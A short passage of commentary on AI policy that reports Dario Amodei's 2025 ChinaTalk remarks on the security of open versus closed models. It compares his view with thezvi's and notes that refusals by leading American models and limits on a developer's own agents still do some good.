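Amodei took a different view in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that the security difference between open and closed models was in some ways overblown, because a model's power mattered most. A weak open model does little harm, and thieves might steal a powerful closed one. But he also said he didn't want a very powerful model released to China, so he and thezvi may nearly agree about the models that worry thezvi most.

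A single developer can still do some good, since refusals by the newest American models delay criminals by a few months. It can also keep its own agents from breaking into other people's computers, whatever its competitors release.
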